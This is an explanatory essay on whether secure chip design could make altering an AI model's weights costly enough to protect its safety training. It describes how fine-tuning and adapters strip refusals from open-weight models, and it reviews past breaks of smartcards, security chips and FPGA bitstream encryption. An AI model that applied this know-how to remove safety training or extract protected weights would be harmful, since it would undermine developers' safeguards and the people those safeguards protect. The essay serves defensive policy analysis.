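# Can chip design make changing an AI model's weights costly enough to preserve its safety training?

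## Safety training, weights and what a chip can protect

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. There are often billions of them, and they determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. A computer sets the weights during training. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with a vast number of other examples. What the model learns about chemistry or French grammar is spread across the weights, and engineers can seldom identify where a particular fact is stored.

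Developers then train the model further to make it useful. This includes safety training, which makes the model decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Like the rest of training, it adjusts the model's weights, so its effects are stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge. A finished model has no separate safety component that a manufacturer could lock, and anyone who can change the weights can weaken the safety training.

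Weights do nothing until they run on a chip, so chip design is a possible point of control. If a chip made changing the weights expensive enough, some of the people who want an unsafe version of a model would give up. Hardware engineers can draw on decades of work in which they have tried to protect secrets and programs inside devices that the attacker is holding, such as bank cards. Researchers have broken many of these devices and have often published what it took to break them.

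### How further training undoes safety training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and much of it is legitimate. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports so that it reads them better. A variant that needs fewer computing resources leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to run alongside them. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The adapter changes the results that the original weights produce, so the model behaves differently even though the original file is unchanged.

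Either method can remove safety training, because a model trained on examples of compliance learns to comply. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share it. This distinction helps explain why the model is still capable after its safety training is removed. Training a model to refuse changes its willingness to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge remains when the refusals are gone.

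In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how dependably this happens by trying nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some alterations changed the weights, some added adapters, and one disturbed only the values passing through the model as it ran. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. The researchers counted only altered versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, including five that other researchers had deliberately hardened, at least one alteration produced a score above 0.74. The models were fairly small, with up to about 8 billion weights, and the exact scores depend on the grader, but neither easily explains a result that held for all 21 models.

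Hossain and colleagues also count accidental cases, in which a developer weakens the safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmless data for an ordinary product. A chip cannot distinguish a careless developer from a malicious one using the numbers it processes. It can at most enforce a rule about who has permission to change the weights, and whoever holds that permission still has to use it well.

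Developers have tried to solve the problem in software by training models whose safety behaviour survives fine-tuning, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the current methods as quick and easy to undo. Developers also use filters to screen requests and answers, but these are separate from the weights, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company can guard its own hosted service, but those protections don't apply when somebody runs the weights on other hardware.

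### Rewriting in place and altered copies

An attacker can get an unsafe version of a model in two ways. One is to change the weights inside the device that runs them (rewriting in place). The other is to take the weights out of a device or download them, then change them and run the altered copy on different hardware.

Suppose a company sells pharmacies a small machine that uses an AI model to answer questions about medicines. The machine's drive holds a file of the model's weights and a digital signature, which is a number the company computes from the file using a secret key that never leaves its offices. Each time the machine starts, its chip checks the file against the signature. If even one weight has changed, the check fails and the machine does not run, so a pharmacy employee who fine-tunes the model can't use the altered version on that machine.

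But this design doesn't stop the same employee from copying the file to a laptop and fine-tuning the model on a rented server, which performs no check. The pharmacy's machine still works normally and its signature still matches, even while an unsafe version of the model runs elsewhere.

The pharmacy machine has integrity, meaning that nobody can change the data without permission, but it lacks confidentiality, because people can still read the data without permission. To add confidentiality, the company could encrypt the file so that only a key inside the chip unlocks it. The chip would then have to protect both the key and the decrypted weights for as long as the machine is in use, which is much more work than checking a signature at start-up.

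Confidentiality also helps somewhat against rewriting in place. Fine-tuning computes each adjustment from the current weights, so an attacker who cannot read them does not know what to write. Confidentiality does not help with an open-weight model, because the attacker can prepare the altered version on other hardware and then only needs to get the device to accept it. Only integrity protection can prevent that. A chip can do nothing about altered copies of an ordinary open-weight model. The weights are already public, and as the Combating Terrorism Center points out, nobody can recall them.

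An adapter leaves the original weights file unchanged, so the pharmacy machine's integrity check would pass even if a harmful adapter were running alongside the signed weights. The check would also miss changes made to values inside the model as it runs. To preserve safety training, a check has to cover everything the chip runs, including the software that loads the weights.

### Tampering, and how determined the attacker is

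In Hossain and colleagues' usage, tampering means changing a model. Hardware engineers use the word for physical interference with a device, and they have several terms for how well a protection holds up against it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define them as follows:

- **Anti-tamper:** any measure that makes physical tampering more difficult.
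- **Tamper-proof:** making tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- **Tamper-resistant:** raising the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all.
- **Tamper-evident:** not preventing tampering, but letting an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that it has happened.
- **Tamper-responding** (they write "tamper-respondent"): reacting to tampering that the device detects, for example by deleting keys when somebody opens the enclosure.

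Two of these definitions mention budgets, so they depend on the attackers as much as on the device. A card that counts as tamper-proof when the only relevant attackers are pickpockets may be only tamper-resistant when they include an intelligence agency.

Attackers differ in both their budgets and how much they mind being discovered. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant resources and don't care who finds out.

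A large cloud company with contracts to lose might belong in the first setting. A firm that secretly breaks the terms of a licence belongs in the second, and a hostile state with chips in its own laboratory belongs in the third. Each setting needs different protection. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware could be sufficient where inspectors can occasionally visit. It doesn't deter a criminal whose chips are never inspected, because breaking the seal has no consequences.

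Both works concern the policing of AI chips, for instance to enforce export controls, but their settings carry over to safety training. Chip security has mostly protected a device's user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues observe that in their case the user may be the attacker, and the same is true for safety training. Such an attacker has physical access to the machine and as much time as the job needs. CNAS notes that companies do not typically design commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

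### Physical attacks on chips

Secure hardware has repeatedly faced three broad kinds of physical attack. A side-channel attack extracts a secret, usually a key, from a chip's power use, emissions or timing. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example by changing its supply voltage, to cause an error that helps the attacker, such as passing a check that should fail. An invasive attack opens the chip to image, probe or alter its circuits.

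The pharmacy machine's signature check gives a yes or a no, so it could be vulnerable to a well-placed fault. An encrypted version would also depend on a key, which side-channel and invasive attacks could target. There is evidence both ways on whether such attacks are getting easier. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and the ion-beam tools that can alter a finished chip are becoming cheaper and that side-channel techniques keep improving, but also that chips are gaining layers while their features shrink, which can make a particular circuit harder to find and reach.

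### The first break and the ones after it

The cost of breaking a protection depends on whether someone has done it before. The first-break cost is what it takes to defeat the protection for the first time, including failed attempts and any equipment the attacker has to build. The per-device cost is what it takes to repeat the attack on each further device.

Smartcard evaluators already score the difficulty of developing an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, laboratories award points for difficulty based on factors such as time, expertise and equipment. They give one score for "identification", which means working the attack out and demonstrating it, and another for "exploitation", which means carrying it out on another card with the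 instructions already in hand. If the first attack uncovers a master key common to all the cards, exploitation generally earns no points, because the instructions can include the key.

The laboratories then add the two scores together. That is reasonable for a certificate, but the total can hide how hard the attack is for the second attacker, which is what matters here. On the published scale, a total of 31 earns the highest rating, and a design could in principle reach 31 on identification alone, even if nothing slowed the second attacker down.

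If F is the first-break cost and D the per-device cost, then attacking n devices costs F + nD, or F/n + D per device. With invented figures of $500,000 for F and $200 for D, an attacker would pay $50,200 per device to attack ten devices, but only $250 per device to attack ten thousand. A high first-break cost therefore protects well against attackers who want only a few devices, provided that nobody publishes or sells the method.

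A class break is a break that, once found, works on every device of the same design. Schneier explains the idea with door locks in *Class Breaks* (2016). Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. A flaw in the design of an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make one card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same. Each additional door then takes almost no effort to open, but other class breaks can take much more effort per device. A flaw might exist in every chip of a design and still take a week in a laboratory to exploit on each one, which a defender would much prefer.

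For weights, however, the per-device cost matters only when someone wants to rewrite many machines in place, since altering a thousand machines multiplies that cost by a thousand. Someone who wants an altered copy needs to extract the weights only once, because every machine that runs the same model holds the same weights, and further copies are nearly free. The weights are then like the master key in ENISA's example. Even if a design protects each device very well, one breached unit can permanently expose the model's weights.

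Time also works against the defender. ENISA compares two kinds of bank card. If a card holds individual keys that the bank deactivates within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical, but if it holds keys for the whole system, an attack may succeed even if it takes a year. Stolen weights resemble the system-wide keys because the developer cannot deactivate them, and they keep their value until better models supersede them.

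### How much cost is enough

A chip is useful if it changes what attackers do, even if it can be broken. An attacker will give up if the chip adds more to the cost than they would pay for an unsafe version of the model. If their next best option costs less than the chip adds, they will go elsewhere, perhaps to a comparable model that anyone can download and alter.

Both amounts depend on the attacker, so the same chip can pass the test against one person and fail it against another. A protection that costs $20,000 to defeat would stop a curious teenager and most petty criminals, but not a government that wanted that particular model and had no substitute for it. Altering unprotected weights is cheap, so the hardware would have to account for nearly all of the $20,000.

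The two ways of passing the test also differ greatly in how much safety they provide. An attacker who gives up has no unsafe model, whereas one who switches to another model may be just as dangerous as before, even though the protected model's safety training is intact.

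## Smartcards: thirty years of attack and repair

A smartcard is a plastic card with a small computer in it. Bank cards and phone SIM cards are smartcards, and satellite television companies have long used them to control which channels a subscriber can watch. The card holds a secret key and proves it is genuine by doing a calculation that requires the key. The key should never leave the chip, because anyone who gets it can make a working copy of the card.

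A company that issues smartcards stores its secrets in chips cheap enough to issue by the million, and gives those chips to people it does not entirely trust. How much this matters depends on what the card does. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, pointed out in a talk that phone customers have no real motive to break into their own SIM cards, which only identify them to the network. Pay-TV subscribers do have a motive, because the card stops them from watching channels they haven't paid for. An AI model inside a customer's device is more like the pay-TV card, since the customer may want to change it.

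### How a card guards its key

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) described the typical smartcard of the time as a single chip containing a simple processor and its memory, with the keys in a part of the memory that the card could rewrite. To get at the keys, an attacker can open the chip, disturb its operation or measure it from outside. Designers have developed defences against all three kinds of attack, but many of the defences have had flaws.

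Sensors detect conditions that a normal card reader should not produce, such as an odd supply voltage or a very slow clock signal (the regular pulse that paces the chip's work). The chip then resets itself before an attacker can exploit them. But ordinary readers produce such conditions too. Anderson and Kuhn describe one family of chips whose slow-clock detector gave so many false alarms at power-up that the card's operating system no longer used it.

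Some chips also have a shielding layer, a mesh of fine wires above the circuits that raises an alarm when somebody cuts it. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) reported that meshes made probing harder, but that those in real products had surprising mistakes. The most serious was that a cut wire only set a warning flag, which the card's software then had to check before erasing the memory. A common way of reading out a card disables the software first, so the memory was never erased.

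Designers can also encrypt the bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and its memory, so that a probe picks up only scrambled data. In the smartcards that Kömmerling and Kuhn examined, the scrambling mostly rearranged the wires, which was easy to spot.

Masking protects calculations against side-channel attacks by mixing the secret with a fresh random number. Suppose a chip needs the inverse of a secret number k, which is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. The chip picks a random number m, inverts the product mk, and multiplies the result by m, which gives m × 1/(mk) = 1/k. Someone who measures the chip during the inversion learns about mk rather than k. The mask works only if m has too many possible values to guess.

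None of these measures overcomes a smartcard's lack of a battery. Without one, the card cannot erase its keys while it is out of the reader, and Kömmerling and Kuhn note that an attacker can safely disable the erasing mechanism before switching the chip on. Larger security devices with their own power supply don't have this weakness.

### Pay-TV piracy and the first published breaks

Pay-TV companies were among the first to have these defences broken. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, from about 1994 pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay-TV systems, and later in American and Asian ones. They sold clone cards that let viewers decrypt the channels without paying the broadcaster.

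The industry responded by replacing its cards with new designs several times. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* shows pirate devices for two generations of card from the British broadcaster BSkyB. Card designers also added their own encryption circuits, which forced attackers to work out the function of several thousand transistors. They put many keys and encryption variants into each card and switched between them every few weeks, so an attacker who watched a card at work saw only the variant then in use.

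Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard chip with $30 of supplies from a pharmacy. Their most striking result concerned the DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor security chip used in payment terminals and pay-TV systems. Though not a smartcard, it is closer to an AI device than most smartcards are, because it protected a whole program as well as a key. The program was stored in ordinary memory outside the chip, encrypted with a key unique to that chip, and the chip decrypted it while running it. A European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure on general sale.

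Kuhn extracted all the secrets from some pay-TV systems that used this chip. He developed the attack in less than three months in a student laboratory, with a personal computer and about $300 of parts. He did not open the chip or exploit the statistical weaknesses in its encryption algorithms. The chip encrypted its instructions to keep them confidential but did not check their integrity, so it ran altered ones. Kuhn gradually worked out the encryption by observing their effects.

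Invasive attacks cost more. Kömmerling and Kuhn estimated in 1999 that a complete workstation for placing tiny probes on a chip cost tens of thousands of dollars new, though a patient attacker could assemble one from second-hand equipment for under $10,000. A focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rejoin the wiring inside a finished chip, cost up to half a million dollars, but companies around the world rented theirs out for a few hundred dollars an hour. Kömmerling and Kuhn knew of no effective short-term protection against careful work with these machines.

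An invasive attack takes hours or weeks in a laboratory, but the pirates often didn't have to repeat it for every card. Kömmerling and Kuhn saw them repeatedly use an invasive attack to learn how a card worked, then use that knowledge to develop a cheap attack from outside the chip. This second attack could usually be repeated within seconds on another card of the same type, so the first break was expensive but the cost per additional card was close to zero.

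After reading a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper, a senior official at a government agency agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". Delay has some value for a pay-TV company, which can use the time to prepare its next card.

### MIFARE Classic

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card from the Dutch company NXP, used worldwide for public transport and building access. It is simpler than a full smartcard, with protected memory and a fixed encryption circuit but no programmable processor. Its security depended on a 48-bit key and partly on an encryption algorithm that NXP kept secret.

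Two groups uncovered the Mifare Classic's secret algorithm. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, recovered it from the silicon with a mostly automated method, although engineers commonly thought such work was too expensive. A second group built on their results and announced in March 2008, in Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, that it had reconstructed the algorithm without opening a chip and had cloned a working access card. The group needed no expensive equipment, though recording the necessary signals took several hours.

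A 48-bit key has about 280 trillion possible values. In February 2008, a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO estimated that trying them all would take about nine hours on advanced equipment. That summer, Nohl (2008) put the time at 50 minutes on a $100,000 cluster of specialised chips, and at 30 seconds on an ordinary PC for an attack that exploited the algorithm's mathematical structure. Within months of researchers learning the algorithm, breaking it no longer required expensive equipment.

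Radboud University said about a billion of the cards had been sold. The Register (2008) put the figure as high as two billion, including cards for a new $3 billion Dutch transport system. NXP announced a successor, MIFARE Plus, that could use the standard AES encryption algorithm. It also went to court to stop the researchers from publishing, but the judge ruled against the company in July 2008, according to Radboud University. Cards already in use stayed vulnerable, and operators could only replace them or add other checks.

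### Two breaks of high-security chips

NXP had sold MIFARE Classic as a low-end product. More expensive chips improved considerably over the same years. In the talk *What The Hell Is Inside There?*, Tarnovsky (2009) described several older smartcard chips as "easily probed" and "easily glitched", and listed the newer families that had replaced them, including Infineon's SLE66P/PE.

The following February, Tarnovsky's *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (2010) presented an invasive attack on a chip of that newer generation. The work took six months according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, or about nine according to Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010). The chip had mesh layers and software traps, and Tarnovsky told CBS News that it was "like a ticking time bomb" if an attacker made a mistake. The only equipment price, from LinuxSecurity's *Infineon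 SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*, is for an electron microscope that sells for about $70,000. That excludes months of skilled labour, which probably cost more.

Tarnovsky attacked a version of the chip that serves as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which guards a computer's encryption keys. Tarnovsky said the method would work on the whole Infineon family, including chips in satellite TV equipment and games consoles, but couldn't say whether it would work on other companies' chips. CBS News cites an estimate of up to 100 million computers with TPMs, but this includes TPMs from every manufacturer. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and considered the risk manageable, since "you are just attacking one computer".

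That is a reasonable answer for a TPM, because an attacker who gets the secrets of one laptop has to repeat the physical work on the next.

Fourteen years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a side-channel attack on Infineon's security chips. Roche, who works at the French hardware-testing company NinjaLab, demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5Ci, a device people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. The flaw was in Infineon's software library for digital signatures, where the time taken to invert a secret number depended on the number. Infineon had masked the calculation with a random value, but that value was too small to protect the secret.

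The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but thought the cheaper one would have been enough. The project lasted two years, with long pauses. Once the method existed, an attacker needed a few minutes with an opened device, then about a day of calculation. Roche expected better software to cut the calculation to under an hour. NinjaLab's earlier attack on an NXP chip, published in 2021, had needed about ten hours with the device.

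Roche suspected that the flaw affected every Infineon security chip that ran the company's library, including some in passports and cryptocurrency wallets, but it did not test those products or say how many devices were affected. Infineon had developed a patch with a larger mask by July 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already switched new devices to its own library in May. Neither change helped most existing owners, because manufacturers usually can't update the library on chips already in use, and a YubiKey's software can't be updated at all.

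The practical risk to most of those owners was small. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, and NinjaLab itself advised people to keep using the devices because they still protect against the much more common threat of fake login pages. But others can reproduce the attack. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how the security company NCC Group did so in late 2024 at a client's request.

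### How laboratories score an attack

The Infineon chips had passed the most demanding evaluations available. These take place under Common Criteria, an international system in which independent laboratories test security products and public bodies certify them. For smartcards, the laboratories try to break the card and score the difficulty, or "attack potential", of each successful attack. ENISA published the final text of its current rules for this process in December 2025.

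Points come from five main factors: how long the attack takes, how much expertise it requires, how much the attacker must know about the design, how many sample cards they need, and what equipment they use. An expert, for example, can invent new attacks or adapt complicated ones, while a proficient attacker can adjust settings as a manual describes. The laboratory scores each factor once for identification (working the attack out) and once for exploitation (repeating it).

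Time earns more points in exploitation than in identification. Under ENISA's rules, more than a month's work earns 5 points in identification and 8 in exploitation, while less than an hour earns none in either. In exceptional cases, a laboratory that can justify an estimate of more than four months can award 6 points in identification and 10 in exploitation. These are the maximum scores for time, so Roche's two years would earn at most 6 points in identification, the same as five months would.

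GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists the rating for each range of total scores. A card gets no rating if its easiest known attack scores 15 or less. Its resistance is rated "basic" from 16 to 20, "enhanced-basic" from 21 to 24, "moderate" from 25 to 30, and "high" at 31 or above.

Mao (2025), of the testing laboratory Applus, gives a worked example. The target is a device that checks a digital signature before it installs new software. The attacker disturbs the supply voltage so that the check fails to stop a forged version. Mao scores this under ENISA's sister rules for larger devices with security boxes, which have slightly different point values and a sixth factor for how long the attacker has access to the device:

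| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the device | 2 | 2 |
| Access to samples | 2 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** |

The total is 28, which rates as moderate resistance. The pharmacy machine in the previous section relies on this kind of check, and an attack on it would count as rewriting in place. The second attacker in Mao's example still has to obtain samples and equipment, so half the points remain after the method is published. If an attack with the same identification score instead revealed a secret shared by every device, such as a master key or a model's weights, exploitation would normally score zero. The total would then be 14, which is too low for any rating on the smartcard scale.

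A good rating means that a competent laboratory looked for attacks and found none below a certain difficulty, though easier attacks may exist. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip and considers it unlikely that an evaluator will spend more than three months attacking one. Tarnovsky spent at least twice that. Evaluators have advantages that outsiders lack, including access to the source code, but the flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations over 14 years. Those evaluations were probably not independent, since laboratories build on earlier findings and may look in the same places.

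Ratings also become outdated. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators count the work of inventing a new kind of attack only until a date set by the certification bodies. After that, they treat the technique as established, and the same attack on the same card scores lower. Nobody can convert a score of 31 into a sum of money, so a developer could not tell from a certificate whether a chip would deter a particular attacker.

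The scoring may be too pessimistic in assuming that whoever works out an attack shares full instructions with everyone else. ENISA acknowledges that rival criminal organisations might not do this. A gang that sells clone cards has a reason to keep its method secret. But someone who has removed a model's safety training may prefer to give the modified model away, and then other people don't need the method.

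### Why banks can live with broken cards

Banks still rely on smartcards despite these attacks because they only need each attack to be unprofitable, which is easier than making it impossible. Let F again be the first-break cost and D the cost of repeating the attack on each card, and let V be what a criminal can get from one card before the bank stops it. Attacking n cards is profitable only if n(V − D) is greater than F. If V is less than D, each additional card adds to the criminal's loss. In an invented example where D is $1,000 and V is $400, the criminal loses $600 per card even if the method is free.

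Banks can influence both numbers. Giving each card its own key stops D from falling to almost nothing after the first successful attack. Radboud University warned that a MIFARE Classic system in which all cards share a key would be extremely vulnerable, and that separate keys would make abuse harder but not impossible. Attackers can still repeat a cheap attack on each card, so separate keys help most when each break needs laboratory work.

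To keep V low, a bank can limit how much a card may spend and check transactions online as they happen. It can also cancel a card when the owner reports it missing or payments look suspicious, and send a new one with a new key. Kömmerling and Kuhn add that a bank card's owner gains little by extracting its keys, because the owner already has all the access they provide. Anderson and Kuhn recommended designing systems to survive the loss of a moderate number of cards, with lists of cancelled cards and procedures for recovery. They worried about the electronic wallets of the 1990s, most of which stored secrets shared across the whole system in shopkeepers' terminals.

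### What carries over to a model's weights

The smartcard defense of giving each device a separate key applies only partly to AI weights. A developer can encrypt each device's copy of the weights with a different key, as Dallas Semiconductor did with programs, so that a key from one device won't unlock the file in another. But an attacker who wants an altered copy needs to break only one device, so the attack is worthwhile whenever the model is worth more than F + D to that attacker.

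Separate keys protect against rewriting weights in place much as they protect banks. If each device accepts changes only under its own key, an attacker must extract a thousand keys to alter a thousand devices. An attack like Tarnovsky's would require delicate laboratory work on each device. An attack like EUCLEAK would take a few minutes of measurement and up to a day of calculation per device, so a determined group could alter a modest number of them.

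Online checks work because anyone who uses a stolen secret to clone a card has to present the clone for payment, and the bank can refuse it. Roche describes a similar check for login devices, in which a website can detect a clone because the clone's count of past logins no longer matches the website's. An altered copy of a model never has to contact the developer, so the developer has no chance to refuse it. A developer could still check devices that remain in contact, for example before sending them updates, but that again helps only against rewriting in place.

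Replacement worked for pay-TV because the pirates were stealing access to future programmes. When the broadcaster issued new cards and changed its keys, the old clones stopped working. Stolen weights are more like a recording of a programme that has already aired, because the copy will still run even if the developer replaces every device and key. Card issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about three to five years. ENISA therefore suggests that period as a cautious limit on how long an attack on a card can take and still be useful, but there is no comparable limit for an attack on a model.

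A larger secret is also harder to protect in hardware. Roche notes that makers of secure chips keep them simple, with few functions and little software, because a simple chip gives attackers fewer ways to attack it and evaluators less to check. The key in Roche's attack was 256 bits long, whereas a model can have billions of weights, which the chip running it has to move constantly between memory and processor.

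Limiting the value per card is the only economic defence that a developer can copy fairly directly. It can put only less capable models in customers' devices and keep the stronger ones in its own data centres, so that a thief gets less from a successful break. But this protection comes from choosing what to ship, and would be just as effective if the chip had no defences.

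## FPGA bitstreams: protecting a large file that a chip loads at start-up

A model's weights are usually too large to stay inside a chip permanently, as the secret in a smartcard does. Their closest precedent is the file that configures an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic engineers can set after manufacture. An FPGA contains a large grid of simple logic cells, and the file, called a bitstream, determines what each cell does and how the cells connect. The same chip might direct internet traffic with one bitstream and process images from a medical scanner with another.

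Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off. The bitstream therefore sits in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, and the FPGA loads it each time the machine starts. Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues pointed out in *Read The Free Bitstream* (2011) that anyone who owns the product can tap the wires between the two chips and record the file. A competitor could then clone the product, and a saboteur could alter it. FPGA makers began to offer bitstream encryption around the year 2000 to prevent this.

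### How far bitstreams resemble weights

The pharmacy machine described earlier has the same layout. Its weights are stored in a file outside the chip. Before using the file, the chip has to check it and, in the encrypted version, also decrypt it.

A model's weights take up much more space than a bitstream, though. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) lists bitstreams of about 0.5 to 48 megabytes for one family of chips. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which is more than 300 times the size of the largest bitstream listed.

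An FPGA also decrypts its bitstream only once per start and then holds the whole configuration on the chip. A chip that runs a language model usually cannot hold all the weights, so it rereads them from nearby memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If the 16-gigabyte model produced 20 tokens a second for a single user, the chip would have to read about 320 gigabytes of weights every second. Decrypting at that speed is much harder than decrypting a bitstream at start-up.

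A thief can do less with a bitstream than with weights. A bitstream works only on one model of FPGA, on a board with the right connections. Xilinx, the largest FPGA maker, doesn't publish how the file encodes a circuit, so anyone who wants to change the design has to reverse-engineer the format first. A thief can run stolen weights on any computer with enough memory and fine-tune them with free software. A copy of the weights is also worth more, because a manufacturer might use a bitstream in a single product, while a developer might use the same weights in many products and data centres. The history of bitstream protection is therefore a better guide to how a chip's protection fails than to how much harm would follow if the chip were protecting weights.

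### The protection on Xilinx 7-Series chips

Researchers have studied Xilinx's 7-Series most closely. According to Ender and colleagues, Xilinx had about half of the FPGA market, and the 7-Series brought in about 35% of its revenue in 2018. The chips provide confidentiality and integrity (which FPGA engineers usually call authenticity).

To keep the bitstream confidential, the product's designer encrypts it with AES-256 (AES with a 256-bit key) and stores the same key in the chip, either in permanent fuses or in a small battery-powered memory. When encryption is on, the chip also blocks the debugging function that normally lets engineers read back a loaded design.

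To let the chip check that the file is authentic, the designer's software computes a short tag, called an HMAC, from the file's contents and a second secret key. The chip repeats the calculation and rejects the file if its result doesn't match the tag. The same key makes and checks the tag, so anyone who gets the key can forge a valid tag. The pharmacy machine avoids this risk by using a digital signature, which its chip checks with a public key that can't be used for forgery. On the 7-Series, the HMAC key is inside the encrypted bitstream.

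### Attacks that measured the chip

The first published break of bitstream encryption was on an older Xilinx chip, the Virtex-II Pro. Xilinx had claimed that the encryption could withstand most attacks by well-funded intelligence agencies. Moradi and colleagues recovered all three keys by measuring the chip's power consumption during a single start-up and then doing a modest amount of computation. They did not know beforehand how the decryption circuit worked.

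The size of the file helped the attackers. This kind of side-channel attack relies on finding a faint statistical pattern across many measurements, and the chip decrypts a bitstream in small blocks, all with the same keys. This chip's bitstream was about 560,000 bytes, or 70,000 blocks of eight bytes, so one start-up produced about 70,000 measurements. A 16-gigabyte file of weights contains a billion 16-byte AES blocks. If a chip decrypted all of them with one key, an attacker would have far more measurements than anyone has needed against an FPGA.

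Moradi, Kasper and Paar (2012) extended the work to the Virtex-4 and Virtex-5, which used AES-256, in *Black-Box Side-Channel Attacks Highlight the Importance of Countermeasures*. They needed 60,000 measurements from one start-up, and four graphics processors took four and a half hours to find the key. These early attacks used circuit boards built for power measurement, so an attacker would have had to modify a real product's board slightly.

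Moradi and Schneider (2016), in *Improved Side-Channel Analysis Attacks on Xilinx Bitstream Encryption*, removed both inconveniences. They measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a small probe held close to it, and reduced the calculation enough for an ordinary desktop computer to do it. The attack required a fast oscilloscope and considerable skill, but it had become cheaper over five years. The earlier attack was on a discontinued chip, while this one worked on three generations of chips, including the 7-Series, which Xilinx was still selling.

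Ender and colleagues also describe problems with other manufacturers' chips. They cite a 2014 side-channel attack on FPGAs from Altera, Xilinx's main competitor, and a 2012 finding by Skorobogatov and Woods about the ProASIC3, from Actel (later Microsemi). The ProASIC3 keeps its configuration in permanent memory inside the chip, so an attacker can't record the file as it loads at start-up. But Skorobogatov and Woods found a flaw in its test interface, possibly a deliberate backdoor, that let them read out the design even with encryption enabled. Pretterhofer (2021), in *Bitstream Encryption Vulnerabilities*, notes that their work also involved power analysis. Storing a secret file inside the chip therefore protects it only if the chip has no overlooked way to read it out.

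More elaborate attacks use light. In 2017, Tajik and colleagues directed near-infrared light through the back of a 7-Series chip and read the decrypted bitstream inside it, without needing the key. The equipment was expensive, but the result matters for weights because a chip can expose decrypted data even if its key is perfectly protected. According to Pretterhofer, Lohrke and colleagues used a laser in 2018 to heat parts of a newer UltraScale chip and recovered the key from its battery-powered memory. Xilinx had earlier recommended storing keys in that kind of memory rather than in fuses, which it considered easy to reverse-engineer.

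### Starbleed

In April 2020, Ender and colleagues announced Starbleed, the first published attack on 7-Series encryption that did not require physical measurements of the chip.

Besides a circuit design, a bitstream contains commands for the chip's configuration engine, a small fixed circuit that manages loading. The commands determine what the engine does with the data that follows. A 7-Series chip decrypts the commands and carries them out as they arrive, but it can check the HMAC only when it reaches the end of the file. In their conference slides, Ender and colleagues call this error "use before validate".

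An attacker who altered the encrypted file could therefore make the chip act on a false command and leave a small piece of the decrypted design where outside equipment could read it. The chip later detected the wrong tag, rejected the file and reset itself, as Xilinx intended, but the piece was still readable. By repeating this enough times, the attacker got the whole design. The chip did the decryption, so the attacker didn't need to learn the AES key, which never left the chip.

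Authentication failed too. The HMAC key was inside the encrypted file, so once the encryption had failed, the attacker could read the key and calculate a correct tag for any file. Ender and colleagues also found that they could use the chip to encrypt files of their own, which it then accepted as genuine. AES and HMAC were both sound, but the chip used them in the wrong order and made one protection depend on the other.

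Each repetition took 7.9 milliseconds and revealed four bytes. At that speed, reading the bitstream of a mid-sized Kintex-7 chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Ender and colleagues estimated 18 minutes for the smallest chip they listed and about 26 hours for the largest. Forging a complete file took as long as reading one, but changing only part of the design took less time.

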